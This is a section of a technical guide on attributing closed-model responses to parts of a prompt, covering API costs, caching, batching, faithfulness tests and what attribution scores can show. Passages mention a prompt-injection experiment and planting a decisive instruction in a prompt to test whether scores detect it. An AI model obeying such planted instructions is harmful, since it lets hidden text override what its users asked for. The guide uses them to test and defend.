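
### Calls by method

The table assumes one response per version, except for DBSA, which generates 40 by default. Here n is the number of parts.

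| Method | Assumption | 15 parts | 100 parts | 500 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One altered prompt per part | 16 | 101 | 501 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 100 random orders | 1,402 | 9,902 | 49,902 |
| LIME | Limit of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| C-LIME | Ten altered prompts per part | 151 | 1,001 | 5,001 |
| DBSA | Three swaps per word | 1,840 | 12,040 | 60,040 |
| SPEX | Interactions of up to five parts | No published figure | About 20,000 | Tens of thousands |
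| ProxySPEX | 2 to 8 times n log₂ n | 117–469 | 1,329–5,315 | 8,966–35,863 |

LIME's figure is constant because Rezaee and colleagues limited the method to 1,000 calls per prompt in the ESCI study. That allows about 67 calls per part for a prompt with 15 parts but only two for a prompt with 500, so the scores for the longer prompt would be much less reliable.

The figures for SPEX and ProxySPEX come from Butler and colleagues. They tested the n log₂ n range as a rule of thumb, based on the theory of recovering a few large effects from a limited number of measurements, so it isn't guaranteed to be enough for a particular prompt. In their tests, extra calls kept improving ProxySPEX, while the linear LASSO model stopped improving. Someone using a linear model should therefore check whether its predictions are still improving before paying for more calls.

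Some methods are also much more precise than others for the same number of calls. Suppose a prompt has 500 parts, a particular answer appears in about half of all responses, and the user can make 10,020 calls. Leave-one-out with 20 responses per version gives each score a standard error of about 0.16. If the user instead sends 10,020 different random halves of the prompt once each, every response contributes to all 500 scores, and the standard error falls to about 0.01. But these scores measure average effects when half the prompt is missing. If the parts are single words, the altered prompts will be mostly nonsense, so the extra precision may be of little use.

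### A worked bill

Computing a leave-one-out score for each word in a 500-word prompt requires 501 versions of the prompt, counting the original. With 20 responses per version, this takes 10,020 calls. At 700 tokens a prompt, the input comes to about 7 million tokens.

We compare the cost of two models, assuming 100 visible tokens per response. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and its reasoning can be switched off. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. For Astra, we also assume 1,000 hidden tokens per response.

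The second pair of columns covers scoring sentences first and then words. If the prompt has 25 sentences, the first stage takes 26 × 20 = 520 calls. The user then scores the 60 words in the three highest-scoring sentences. This stage reuses the responses to the original prompt and takes another 1,200 calls, for a total of 1,720.

| Cost | Every word, Luna | Every word, Astra | Sentences first, Luna | Sentences first, Astra |
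|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.70 | $56.11 | $0.12 | $9.63 |
| Visible output | $0.50 | $40.08 | $0.09 | $6.88 |
| Hidden reasoning | $0 | $400.80 | $0 | $68.80 |
| Embeddings | $0.02 | $0.02 | Under $0.01 | Under $0.01 |
| Total | $1.22 | $497.01 | $0.21 | $85.31 |

Hidden reasoning makes up about 80% of Astra's bill in both cases. If each response used 5,000 hidden tokens instead of 1,000, scoring every word would cost about $2,100.

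Some other leading models cost less per token. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 for input and $20 for output, and Google Cloud lists the same prices for Gemini 4 Argon from December 1, 2026. Either would halve Astra's bill if the token counts were the same, but models can differ widely in how many reasoning tokens they use. Prices also change quickly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra's input and output prices are 20% lower than those of GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September.

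Even at $497, the scores would be rough. Twenty responses per version are enough to reliably detect only a very large change, such as an answer's share falling from 90% to 50%. The money is better spent on testing fewer parts with more responses to each. Extra responses to the original prompt are especially good value because every score depends on them. Generating 200 instead of 20 adds less than 2% to the number of calls and lowers the standard error of every score from about 0.16 to 0.12 when the answer's share is near 50%.

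### Coarse-to-fine search

Scoring large parts first gave the biggest saving in the worked bill. If each large part contains H small ones and the user splits a fraction β of the large parts, the number of calls falls to roughly

1/H + β

of the number for leave-one-out. Here H is 20 and β is 3/25, which gives 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17.

*AttriBoT* saves more computation because it also shortens the prompt before the second stage. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel's formula implies about 16 times less computation for this example, compared with about six times less if the full prompt is kept. On a commercial API, however, shorter prompts reduce only the input cost, a small part of Astra's bill, so the saving is rarely worth the risk of changing the scores.

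The search saves nothing if most large parts pass the threshold. A method that repeatedly splits parts in half and never discards one makes about twice as many altered prompts as leave-one-out.

### Prompt caching

With prompt caching, the provider stores its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another request begins with the same text. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $0.40 per million tokens for reused text, a twentieth of the normal input price.

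The provider can reuse calculations from the original prompt only up to the point where the altered prompt first differs, because a model's calculations for each token depend on all the tokens before it. Almost all the work is reusable if the altered prompt lacks only its last sentence, but none is if it lacks its first. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel calculate that caching saves about half the computation of leave-one-out on average. It saves much less for methods that remove a random half of the parts, since on average only one part comes before the first gap. Moving the scored text to the end of the prompt would help, but the scores would then be for a different prompt.

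Caching saves much more money when the user requests several responses to the same version of a prompt. Suppose the version has 20,000 tokens and the user wants 20 responses from Astra. Without caching, the input costs $3.20. With caching, the first request costs $0.20 and the other 19 cost less than a cent each, for a total of $0.35. The responses still vary, because the provider reuses only its processing of the prompt.

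The first request costs more because storing text for 30 minutes costs $10 per million tokens, 1.25 times the normal input price. Anthropic charges the same multiple for five minutes of storage. Caching therefore raises the cost of any version that the user sends only once. Providers have also typically set a minimum length of 1,024 tokens or more, so the 700-token prompt in the worked bill might not qualify for caching.

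### Batches, shorter responses and early stopping

A batch is a large set of requests that the provider processes later, at a lower price. Anthropic takes 50% off both input and output and lets customers combine this with caching. OpenAI and Google also charge half price. The discount would reduce Astra's bill for the sentences-first search from $85 to $43. The discount also applies to hidden reasoning, which makes it more useful than caching for short prompts.

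Shorter responses save money because each output token costs five times as much as an input token on both models in the worked bill. If the answer appears in the first five tokens, stopping there would cut the cost of Astra's visible output for scoring every word from $40 to $2. A limit on output tokens is better than an instruction to answer in one word, because the instruction changes the prompt under study. But on reasoning models the limit often includes hidden tokens, so a low one can end the response before any visible text appears. A lower reasoning setting saves far more, but is suitable only if the user just wants to explain the model's behaviour at that setting.

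The user can also stop sampling once a result is clear. Stopping as soon as a p-value falls below 5% produces too many false discoveries, because each extra look is another chance to cross the threshold by luck. The user can avoid this by fixing a rule in advance and stopping only when further responses can't change the decision. Suppose the original prompt leads to a particular answer 90% of the time, and the rule is to flag a word if at least eight of 20 responses to the prompt without that word give a different answer. Sampling can stop at the eighth different answer, since the word is then certain to be flagged, or at the thirteenth matching one, since eight different answers are then impossible.

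Under this rule, a word with no effect needs about 14 responses on average. If few words matter, scoring 500 words takes roughly 7,200 calls instead of 10,020. The rule wrongly flags about one in 2,400 words that have no effect, and it detects 87% of words whose removal lowers the answer's share to 50%.

### Rate limits and waiting time

Providers limit how many requests and tokens a customer can send per minute. Anthropic has three standard tiers, called Start, Build and Scale, with progressively higher limits. The slower of the two limits sets the minimum time:

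minutes ≥ the larger of (calls / requests per minute) and (tokens / tokens per minute)

With a limit of 500 requests and 200,000 input tokens per minute, the 10,020 calls in the worked bill would take at least 20 minutes under the request limit and 35 under the token limit. Sending them one at a time would take almost 28 hours if each response took ten seconds.

The cheapest options are often the slowest. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI offers 30% off eligible background requests that it can complete within two hours, and 40% off those it can complete within eight. A sentences-first search needs two rounds, because the user has to see the sentence scores before choosing which words to test. With the eight-hour option, the search could take 16 hours. Early stopping needs more rounds, so it rarely combines well with batches. Someone investigating an urgent failure may want to pay full price for the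 first round and use a discount for any follow-up.

### When a trained explainer pays for itself

A trained explainer such as ESCI breaks even after

prompts = training calls / calls per prompt with the alternative

For ESCI and LIME, Rezaee and colleagues arrive at 20,000 / 1,000 = 20 prompts. This result depends heavily on the choice of LIME with 1,000 calls. The prompts in their tests have about 15 sentences on average, and other methods need far fewer calls for prompts of that length:

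| Alternative | Calls for 15 sentences | Prompts to break even |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, as in the ESCI study | 1,000 | 20 |
| ProxySPEX, upper end of the range | 469 | 43 |
| Leave-one-out, 20 responses per version | 320 | 63 |
| C-LIME, ten altered prompts per sentence | 151 | 133 |
| Leave-one-out, one response per version | 16 | 1,250 |

The calculation also assumes that one explainer works for all prompts. Rezaee and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are specific to a task, so a company with two kinds of prompt might need 40,000 calls. A new version of the closed model would probably require retraining the explainer. The optional step of testing shortened prompts on the closed model adds calls too. Training took about 30 hours on two T4 graphics processors.

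Finally, the comparison assumes that the two methods' scores are equally good. In the study's removal tests on Llama's biographies, LIME scored slightly higher than ESCI when an entailment model judged the results (0.131 to 0.108) and far higher on embedding similarity (0.301 to 0.023). A user who cares about embedding similarity would save money with ESCI but get a much worse explanation.

The explainer is trained mainly on ordinary prompts and responses, which a company that already uses the model may have in its logs. If the company has 20,000 suitable pairs and permission to use them, it can skip most of the initial calls, and the explainer could start saving money almost immediately.

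## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Every method described so far returns a list of scores, even for a prompt in which no part affected the response. To test whether the scores reflect what affected the response, the user has to edit the prompt in ways that should matter according to the scores and check whether the closed model's responses change accordingly.

### Why agreement with labels is not enough

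*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes how convincing people find an explanation (its plausibility) from how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning (its faithfulness). The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when the explanation has legal consequences. Users of a closed model cannot observe its reasoning, so they can test only whether the attribution scores match how responses change when parts of the prompt change, which is a narrower kind of faithfulness.

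A test in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with using labels instead. Each of its 2,000 prompts joins part of a story to a science passage, followed by a question that can be answered from the science passage. In one prompt, the question is where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place, and the answer given in the passage is the leaves. An attribution method does well if it gives high scores to the labelled words in the science passage and low scores to the story. But many language models learned about photosynthesis in training and would answer "leaves" without the passage. Faithful scores for such a model would be close to zero throughout the passage, so they would do badly on this test.

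The results table in that paper describes the labelled words as human-annotated, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking chose them. The two models' choices overlapped closely, with an F1 score of 0.91 out of 1. This overlap shows that both models can recognize the evidence for an answer, but it doesn't show that the model under test used that evidence. Human labels, including those Picov and Goru wrote to test RoPE-LIME, have the same weakness.

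Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, take a different view of cases like the photosynthesis question. They want a passage that supports a correct answer to score high even if the model already knew its content. That is a reasonable aim for checking evidence, but such a score measures how well the passage supports the answer rather than how much the passage influenced it.

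Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence of faithfulness too, because the methods may share a mistake. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared several ways of scoring features inside a model. Agreement between the methods did not track their agreement with measured causal effects. The study did not cover methods that score parts of a prompt, but the same could easily happen with them.

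### The standard tests

The usual tests alter the prompt and measure the response again. In the table, v is the value function, which is higher when the response stays closer to the original or gives a particular answer more often. T is the set of the k highest-scoring parts of the prompt.

| Test | What the user computes | Better result | Works with text-only access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | v(all parts) − v(all parts except T) | Higher | Yes |
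| Sufficiency | v(all parts) − v(only T) | Lower | Yes |
| Deletion curve | The fall in v after removing the top part, the top two, and so on | Larger area under the curve | Yes |
| Top-k log-probability drop | Comprehensiveness, with the log probability of the original response as v | Higher | No |
| Linear datamodeling score | The rank correlation between predicted and actual v for random altered prompts | Higher | Yes |

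Computing the top-k log-probability drop requires scoring a fixed response. The APIs for the leading closed models don't allow this, so users have to use comprehensiveness and a text-based measure instead.

A method scores better on the area under a deletion curve if it puts the most important parts first. Suppose removing one, two and three parts lowers an answer's share by 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. The average fall, a simple version of the area, is 0.63. If another method puts the most important part third, the falls might be 0, 0.1 and 0.8, with an average of 0.3.

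Papers differ on whether higher or lower scores are better. Rezaee and colleagues report how much of the response survives each change instead of how much is lost, so high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) plots the remaining probability in its deletion curves, so a smaller area under the curve is better.

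### A worked example

The linear datamodeling score, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues used to test ContextCite, measures how well attribution scores predict the effects of randomly deleting parts of the prompt. The predicted result for an altered prompt is the sum of the scores of the parts it keeps. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual results.

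The table shows this test on six altered versions of the refund prompt. Approval requires the refund rule (C) and at least one of the two purchase sentences (A and B). The customer's name (D) has no effect.

| Sentences kept | Actual approval rate | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.9 | 0.800 | 0.8 |
| A, C | 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.8 |
| B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.8 |
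| C, D | 0.1 | 0.533 | 0.8 |
| A, B | 0.1 | 0.267 | 0 |
| B, D | 0.1 | 0.133 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.89 for the Shapley values and 0.71 for leave-one-out. Leave-one-out does worse because it gives A and B no credit, so it predicts the same result for C and D as for A and C. A top-1 test would give both methods the same score, since both rank C first and removing C lowers the approval rate by 0.8.

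Only the order of the predictions affects the score. The Shapley values wrongly predict a fairly high approval rate when the prompt keeps C and D. This error would lower R-squared, but it doesn't affect the score here because the prediction is still lower than those for the three prompts with a 90% rate.

Six altered prompts are too few to test reliably whether an attribution is faithful. Even with no ties, a random ranking of six items has a correlation of 0.71 or more about 7% of the time. With 50 altered prompts, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.14.

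Random variation in the responses also limits how high the correlation can be. The user can estimate this limit by measuring the same altered prompts twice. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.64, even perfect scores would correlate with either set at only about 0.8, the square root of 0.64.

### When the tests disagree

A part of the prompt can pass one test and fail another. If a notice and a leaflet both give a clinic's closing time, the notice passes the sufficiency test because keeping only the notice preserves the answer. It fails the comprehensiveness test because the leaflet still provides the answer when the notice is removed. The refund rule passes the comprehensiveness test because removing it ends the approvals, but it fails the sufficiency test because keeping it alone doesn't restore them.

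Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes in the model's output. If the scores predict every change correctly, doubling them leaves the highest-scoring parts the same but makes infidelity much worse.

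Shanklin and colleagues argue that no choice among these tests is neutral, and that the purpose of the explanation has to justify the choice. This seems right for prompts. Someone who wants to shorten a prompt should test sufficiency. Someone asking whether an agent would have acted differently without a suspicious sentence should test comprehensiveness, and someone planning many small edits needs scores that predict the effects of those edits.

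The number of parts removed can also change which method looks best. Trinh and colleagues tested four methods on Llama 3 8B by checking whether the model still answered correctly with only the top-scoring passages, and then without them, and combined the two results into one score. TracLLM scored highest with one passage (0.61), AttriBoT with two (0.50) and ContextCite with three (0.56). Many of the underlying figures are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that the context raised accuracy by only a few percentage points. If so, very small differences may have determined the ranking.

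Faithfulness scores also depend on whether the user deletes words or masks them. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports word-removal tests on Tev1-0.8B, a small model that returns decisions. For one Shapley-based method, masking words instead of deleting them made both scores worse, lowering comprehensiveness from 0.664 to 0.598 and raising sufficiency from 0.260 to 0.383. Methods that remove several words at once still beat leave-one-out and random selection with either deletion or masking, so the comparison between methods was more reliable than the scores themselves.

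Comparisons between models are riskier. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly improved a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations for ordinary inputs. They exploited the difference between ordinary inputs and the fragments that these tests create. Attributions may therefore score higher on one closed model than on another only because the two models handle fragments differently.

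### MExGen's deletion results

Monteiro Paes and colleagues used deletion curves to compare C-LIME, L-SHAP and leave-one-out with P-SHAP, an algorithm from the SHAP library that scores clusters of tokens. The figures below are areas under the curves, and higher is better. They come from an earlier version of the study. The comparison of L-SHAP with leave-one-out above is from a later version and used the same 20% limit, but it covered other combinations of model and dataset.

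| Model and dataset | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | P-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBART, XSUM summaries | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Flan-UL2, XSUM summaries | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| DistilBART, CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Flan-UL2, CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Flan-T5-Large, SQuAD questions | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

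C-LIME leads or ties for the lead in every row except the third, although the paper describes it as consistently better than the other methods. Its lead over leave-one-out is only 0.3 to 1.3 for DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large, where the scores came from log probabilities.

The lead is larger for Flan-UL2, at 2.9 and 3.4. Flan-UL2 is an open model, but the API used to call it returned only text, so these two rows are the closest to the situation of a closed-model user. The lead may be larger here because removing a single part often leaves the text unchanged, which gives leave-one-out nothing to rank by, while C-LIME also removes several parts together. If so, C-LIME's extra calls are more worthwhile with text-only access than with log probabilities.

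The table has no random baseline, so it doesn't show how much of each area would come from deleting text at random. Rows for different models aren't comparable, because the response measure was log probability for DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large but a text-based measure for Flan-UL2.

### ESCI's results depend on the measure

The biography test by Rezaee and colleagues, described earlier, also covered LIME, string matching and their own trained explainer, ESCI. The table gives the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B under three measures. The gap is how well the target model reproduces a sentence using only the selected facts, minus how well it does so using only the remaining ones.

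| Method | Entailment | Embedding similarity | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, text-only version | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.083 | −0.015 | −0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (its own account) | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.050 | −0.010 | −0.064 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

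String matching selects the facts that share distinctive words or numbers with the sentence, allowing for small differences in spelling. Its gap is less than half of LIME's under entailment but larger than LIME's under log likelihood (0.725 against 0.421). Log likelihood depends on exact wording, so removing a fact that shares a date or name with the sentence lowers it sharply. Llama's own account looks useful under entailment but is barely better than random selection under the other two measures.

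The researchers use entailment as their gold standard, but it has two problems in this experiment. They dropped the neutral option, so a new biography that omits the topic of a sentence still gets a score somewhere between entailment and contradiction. Llama also copied facts inaccurately. In the paper's sample biography, a baseball player's birth year is 1968 instead of 1969, and his 99 home runs become 379. A new biography with the correct figures would contradict the original, even if the method had selected the right facts. Results for new biographies written from the complete list of facts would have shown how high the entailment score could go.

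Selecting more facts also tends to increase the gap. In the refund example, selecting all four sentences gives the largest possible gap, 0.8, because keeping them all preserves the approvals and removing them all ends the approvals. Selecting a random half gives a gap of zero on average. The random baseline's gap of −0.244 therefore suggests that it usually selected fewer than half of the facts. The other methods, including the models' own accounts, may lead it partly because they selected more facts.

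*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies the same kind of bias in tests that keep each token with a probability equal to its score. A method with higher average scores keeps more tokens and may look better for that reason alone. Huang and Chan rescale each method's scores so that all methods keep the same share of tokens on average. Their tests require the model's embeddings and full probabilities, but a user who receives only text from the API can apply the same principle by removing the same amount of text for every method.

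The paper states that ESCI's gaps under entailment exceed those of the target models' own accounts. This is true for Llama, but Gemma's account of its own biographies had a gap of 0.289, compared with 0.228 for ESCI. ESCI did better than Gemma under embedding similarity (0.023 versus −0.065) and log likelihood (0.204 versus 0.014). Both target models are open, but the researchers treated them as closed.

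### Circular evaluation

An evaluation is circular if it judges a method by the quantity the method was designed to optimize. The clearest case is the top-1 log-probability drop. Leave-one-out computed from log probabilities always gets the best possible result on this test, because it scores each part by the same drop the test measures. The linear datamodeling score similarly favours ContextCite, which fits its scores to random deletions like those in the test.

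Monteiro Paes and colleagues found direct evidence of this effect when they compared response measures for C-LIME. When the test used log probability or BARTScore, the scores computed with the same measure generally did best. C-LIME still beat P-SHAP in some tests where its scores came from BERTScore and the test used log probability, which is stronger evidence for C-LIME than a win with matching measures.

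Rezaee and colleagues took some care to avoid the problem. They fitted the text-only version of LIME to BERTScore because their tests used entailment and embedding similarity. When they compared ESCI with methods that use a model's internals, they reported only entailment, since log likelihood would have favoured methods that rely on it. Different measures can still share components, though. ESCI's sentence embeddings come from the same model that the researchers used to test embedding similarity. ESCI had a small gap on that test, so the overlap can't have helped it much.

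Testing an attribution on the same responses used to compute it is also circular. Suppose an answer appears in half of all responses, none of the prompt's 50 parts affects it, and the user removes each part in turn and generates 20 responses. Removing the part with the highest score will typically appear to lower the answer's share by about 25 percentage points, just by chance. A test on the same responses would show the same drop, while new responses would show none on average.

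A test of faithfulness should use a different response measure from the one used to compute the attribution scores, altered prompts that played no part in computing them, and new responses to all the prompts, including the original.

### Tests on commercial models

Few published tests measure faithfulness on commercial models. Zhou and colleagues studied eleven leading models, but they tested the models' own reports, not scores from a method such as LIME. They also counted a wrong suggestion as having no influence when the model responded by correcting it, even though the suggestion changed the response.

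That study also shows why tests need simple baselines. One rule, which needs no model, credits the user's suggestion whenever the model's answer matches it. Its balanced accuracy is 0.76 to 0.89, where chance is 0.50, because models rarely give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. But the rule performs exactly at chance among answers that match the suggestion, which are the cases in which a user needs help.

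*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) comes closer to testing attribution scores on commercial services. It compares a new method, a Shapley-based method and random selection, each given the same limited number of calls to commercial APIs. One of its two tests is the top-k log-probability drop, which most closed APIs no longer support. The other removes the highest-scoring parts of the context, generates a new response and uses BERTScore to compare it with the original, so it works with text-only access.

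Rezaee and colleagues included GPT-4o mini in their study of ESCI, but they compared the scores for its responses only with other models' judgments, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. So there is little evidence about how faithful the standard methods are on today's closed models, and users have good reason to run their own tests.

### A protocol for a closed model

The following procedure tests a set of scores for a prompt with 20 sentences and a question. It uses only text.

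1. Before looking at the scores, choose the number of sentences to remove (here three), the alteration and a response measure that differs from the one behind the scores.
2. Generate 40 new responses to the original prompt.
3. Remove the three highest-scoring sentences and generate 40 responses. Then keep only those three and the question, and generate another 40.
4. Repeat step 3 with random sentences, using ten random sets of three and four responses to each altered prompt.
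5. Repeat step 3 with the three sentences that share the most distinctive words with the response.
6. Create 50 new altered prompts by removing random sentences, generate eight responses to each, and calculate the linear datamodeling score.
7. Compute the attribution again from new responses, and compare the two rankings.
8. Plant a decisive phrase in a copy of the prompt, compute the scores for that copy, and check that the phrase ranks first.

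Steps 2 to 6 take 680 calls, which would cost about $34 on GPT-6.2 Astra and 8 cents on GPT-6 Luna at the rates in the worked bill. Steps 7 and 8 each cost as much as computing the original scores.

If only 60% of the new responses to the original prompt contain the original answer, no selection of sentences is likely to preserve it more often than that. The random baseline shows how much damage comes from removing any three sentences. The randomly chosen sentences should be about as long as the ones the method selected.

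Word overlap is a more demanding baseline than random selection. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing outputs to training data, reports that earlier benchmarks were heavily biased towards shared wording, which let simple text matching perform well. The same can happen with prompts, because responses often copy from them. Suppose the model gives its original answer in 90% of responses to the full prompt. This falls to 40% when the user removes the method's top three sentences, 45% when word overlap picks the sentences, and 80% when they are picked at random. The method beats random selection, but 40 responses are too few to distinguish 40% from 45%, so word overlap may do just as well for this prompt, and it is free.

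The planted phrase should share no words with the response, or the overlap baseline will find it too. "Answer in French" works well because the response will be in French. The user should first confirm that the phrase changes the response, because the model may ignore it. Planting it in two places tests how the method handles repetition, and leave-one-out will probably fail that version. A harmless sentence of similar length, planted in the same copy of the prompt, should score close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind in their prompt-injection experiment. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a blunt instruction is easier to detect than a date or a "not".

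A stable ranking isn't necessarily faithful. Word overlap, for example, gives identical scores every time, whether or not they are right. But an unstable ranking is reason enough to reject the scores, or at least to generate more responses before using them.

A test on one prompt is weak evidence about how a method will do on the next. Someone who wants to rely on a method for a whole application should run steps 2 to 5 on a sample of perhaps 30 real prompts and count how often the method beats word overlap on the same prompt. If the method and word overlap were equally good and never tied, the method would win 21 or more of the 30 comparisons only about 2% of the time. When API calls are limited, testing more prompts is usually better than generating more responses to each, because a method's accuracy can vary a good deal between prompts.

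## What the scores can and cannot say about a response

Attribution scores that pass the tests of faithfulness support a claim about how much a specific version of the model changed its responses under a specific kind of alteration. People usually want to conclude more, for example that the model is biased or that it ignored a document, but those claims need other evidence.

### A person's name with a high score

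Rauba and colleagues treat the name's high score in their legal example as a sign of undesired reliance that could prompt further investigation. That is a sensible use of a score. A made-up case shows what the investigation would have to determine.

A prompt states that the police stopped Omar Haddad outside a shop with a jacket he had not paid for, that he has no convictions, and that they have offered him a formal caution. The user asks whether he should accept. The model recommends accepting in 70% of 400 responses. When the user changes the name to Peter Collins, the model recommends accepting in 50%. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 27.

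| Claim | Does it follow? | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| In this prompt, the model recommends the caution more often for Omar Haddad than for Peter Collins | Yes | – |
| With no name in the prompt, the share would be 50% | No | Responses to the prompt with the name deleted |
| The name changes the model's advice in other cases | No | The same swap in a sample of real prompts |
| The model gives people with Arabic names different advice | No | Many names from each group, in many prompts |
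| The model considered his ethnicity | No | Evidence from inside the model |
| The advice was bad | No | A lawyer's assessment of the responses |

The fourth claim matters most to an auditor, but a single pair of names is weak evidence for it, because names also differ in length, in how common they are and in whether a famous person shares them. If names from the same group typically move the share up or down by 10 points, comparing one name from each group will produce a gap of about 14 points by chance. With 20 names from each group, that gap falls to about 3 points.

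The client's name can also get a high score simply because the responses repeat it. Changing the name in the prompt then changes the text of every response, and the embeddings may differ even when the advice is identical. The user can avoid this by replacing the name in all responses with the same placeholder before comparing them, or by counting recommendations, as in this example.

The scores also cannot show whether the name caused one particular response. Out of 100 responses for Haddad, 70 recommend the caution, compared with 50 out of 100 for Collins. If the user could replay the same random draws with the other name, between 20 and 50 of those 70 recommendations would change. The upper limit is 50 because only 50 of the responses for Collins do not recommend the caution. So the chance that a given recommendation depended on the name is between 29% and 71%, and more sampling cannot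 narrow this range.

High scores for words that ought to matter are also easy to overinterpret. They show that a word affects the response, but not whether it does so correctly. In another example, Rauba and colleagues have a model review a contract, and words such as "agreement", "California" and "AI software" score high. They conclude that this validates the model's behaviour and gives legal teams confidence in its outputs. But a model that gets Californian law wrong could be just as sensitive to the word "California", and only someone who knows the law can judge whether the word affects the advice as it should.

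### Effects without visible steps

Scores describe how outputs change with inputs, and very different internal calculations can produce the same changes. Zhou and colleagues draw this distinction explicitly in their study of models' own reports. They measure whether an answer depends on a suggestion and make no claim about whether the model relied on it internally.

A part of the prompt can also affect a response without serving as evidence for it. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that open models wrote significantly different amounts of reasoning for the same mathematics problems when the context changed. When the researchers read the reasoning of one of these models, Qwen3-32B, on problems that came with long irrelevant text, they found that it mentioned the text only briefly, to dismiss it. If shorter reasoning makes mistakes more likely, a high score for the irrelevant text could be correct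 even though nothing in that text supports the wrong answer.

### When the model already knows the fact

A low score has at least three possible explanations. The part may be irrelevant, another part may repeat it (like the two purchase sentences in the refund example), or the model may have learned the same fact in training.

Trinh and colleagues studied the third possibility in July 2026 by controlling what the model knew. They fine-tuned three open models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, on a collection of cybersecurity documents, and kept the original versions for comparison. Their dataset has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six passages, three from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents they held back. They scored the passages on both versions of each model with ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley.

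The rankings changed considerably after fine-tuning. Rank-biased overlap between the rankings before and after ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. This measure is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top places. By our calculation, two random rankings of six passages would average about 0.3, so the lowest results are barely better than chance. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all use the log probability of the response, generally fell after fine-tuning. TokenShapley's scores, which come from the model's internal representations, changed only slightly.

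Trinh and colleagues conclude that attribution rankings depend on what the model knows as well as on the context. This is very likely true, but fine-tuning changes more than a model's knowledge. Comparing the original model with a version fine-tuned on unrelated documents would show how much of the disagreement comes from the overlap in content.

They also tested whether the scores could reveal which passages the model had already seen. Roughly, they took a low score for a relevant passage to mean that the model already knew its content. No method got more than 52% of the labels right, where guessing gives 50%. The test was hard because it used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages. Removing a passage, seen or unseen, may therefore have little effect, leaving almost no difference between the scores of the two kinds.

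A user of a closed model can narrow down the explanation with two tests. One is to send the question without any documents. If the answer stays the same, the model can produce it without them. The other is to change the fact in the document, as with the clinic's closing time earlier, and see whether the answer changes to match. If it does, the document can override what the model learned in training. Neither test shows which source the model used when the document and its training agreed.

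Sun and colleagues try to separate retrieved content from memorized content in a similar way, by comparing a system's behaviour with document retrieval switched on and off. They acknowledge that not every commercial platform has such a switch. The size of their improvement over earlier methods is unclear, since they report the gain in accuracy as 15.74% in one place and 33.94% in another.

### What a deployed system adds to the prompt

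The text a user types may be a small part of what the model reads. According to *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), an application may add general instructions, information about its surroundings, the results of earlier actions, material from long-term memory and a list of available tools. The general instructions are usually in a system prompt, which the operator writes and often keeps hidden.

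Some of these additions depend on what the user wrote. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) describes an agent's action as a draw from probabilities that depend on a fixed system instruction, the current input and the memories retrieved for that input. If we add hidden reasoning, the probability of a response y to a visible prompt x is

P(y | x) = Σ_m Σ_r P(m | x) × P(r | x, s, m) × P(y | x, s, m, r)

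Here, s is the hidden system prompt, m is whatever the system retrieves from memory, documents or tools, and r is the hidden reasoning. The sums cover everything the system might retrieve and every line of reasoning it might write. A real agent may alternate between retrieving and reasoning many times. Changing one part of x can change all three probabilities on the right. A customer who sees only text can estimate the left side, so a score measures the total effect of the change through all three.

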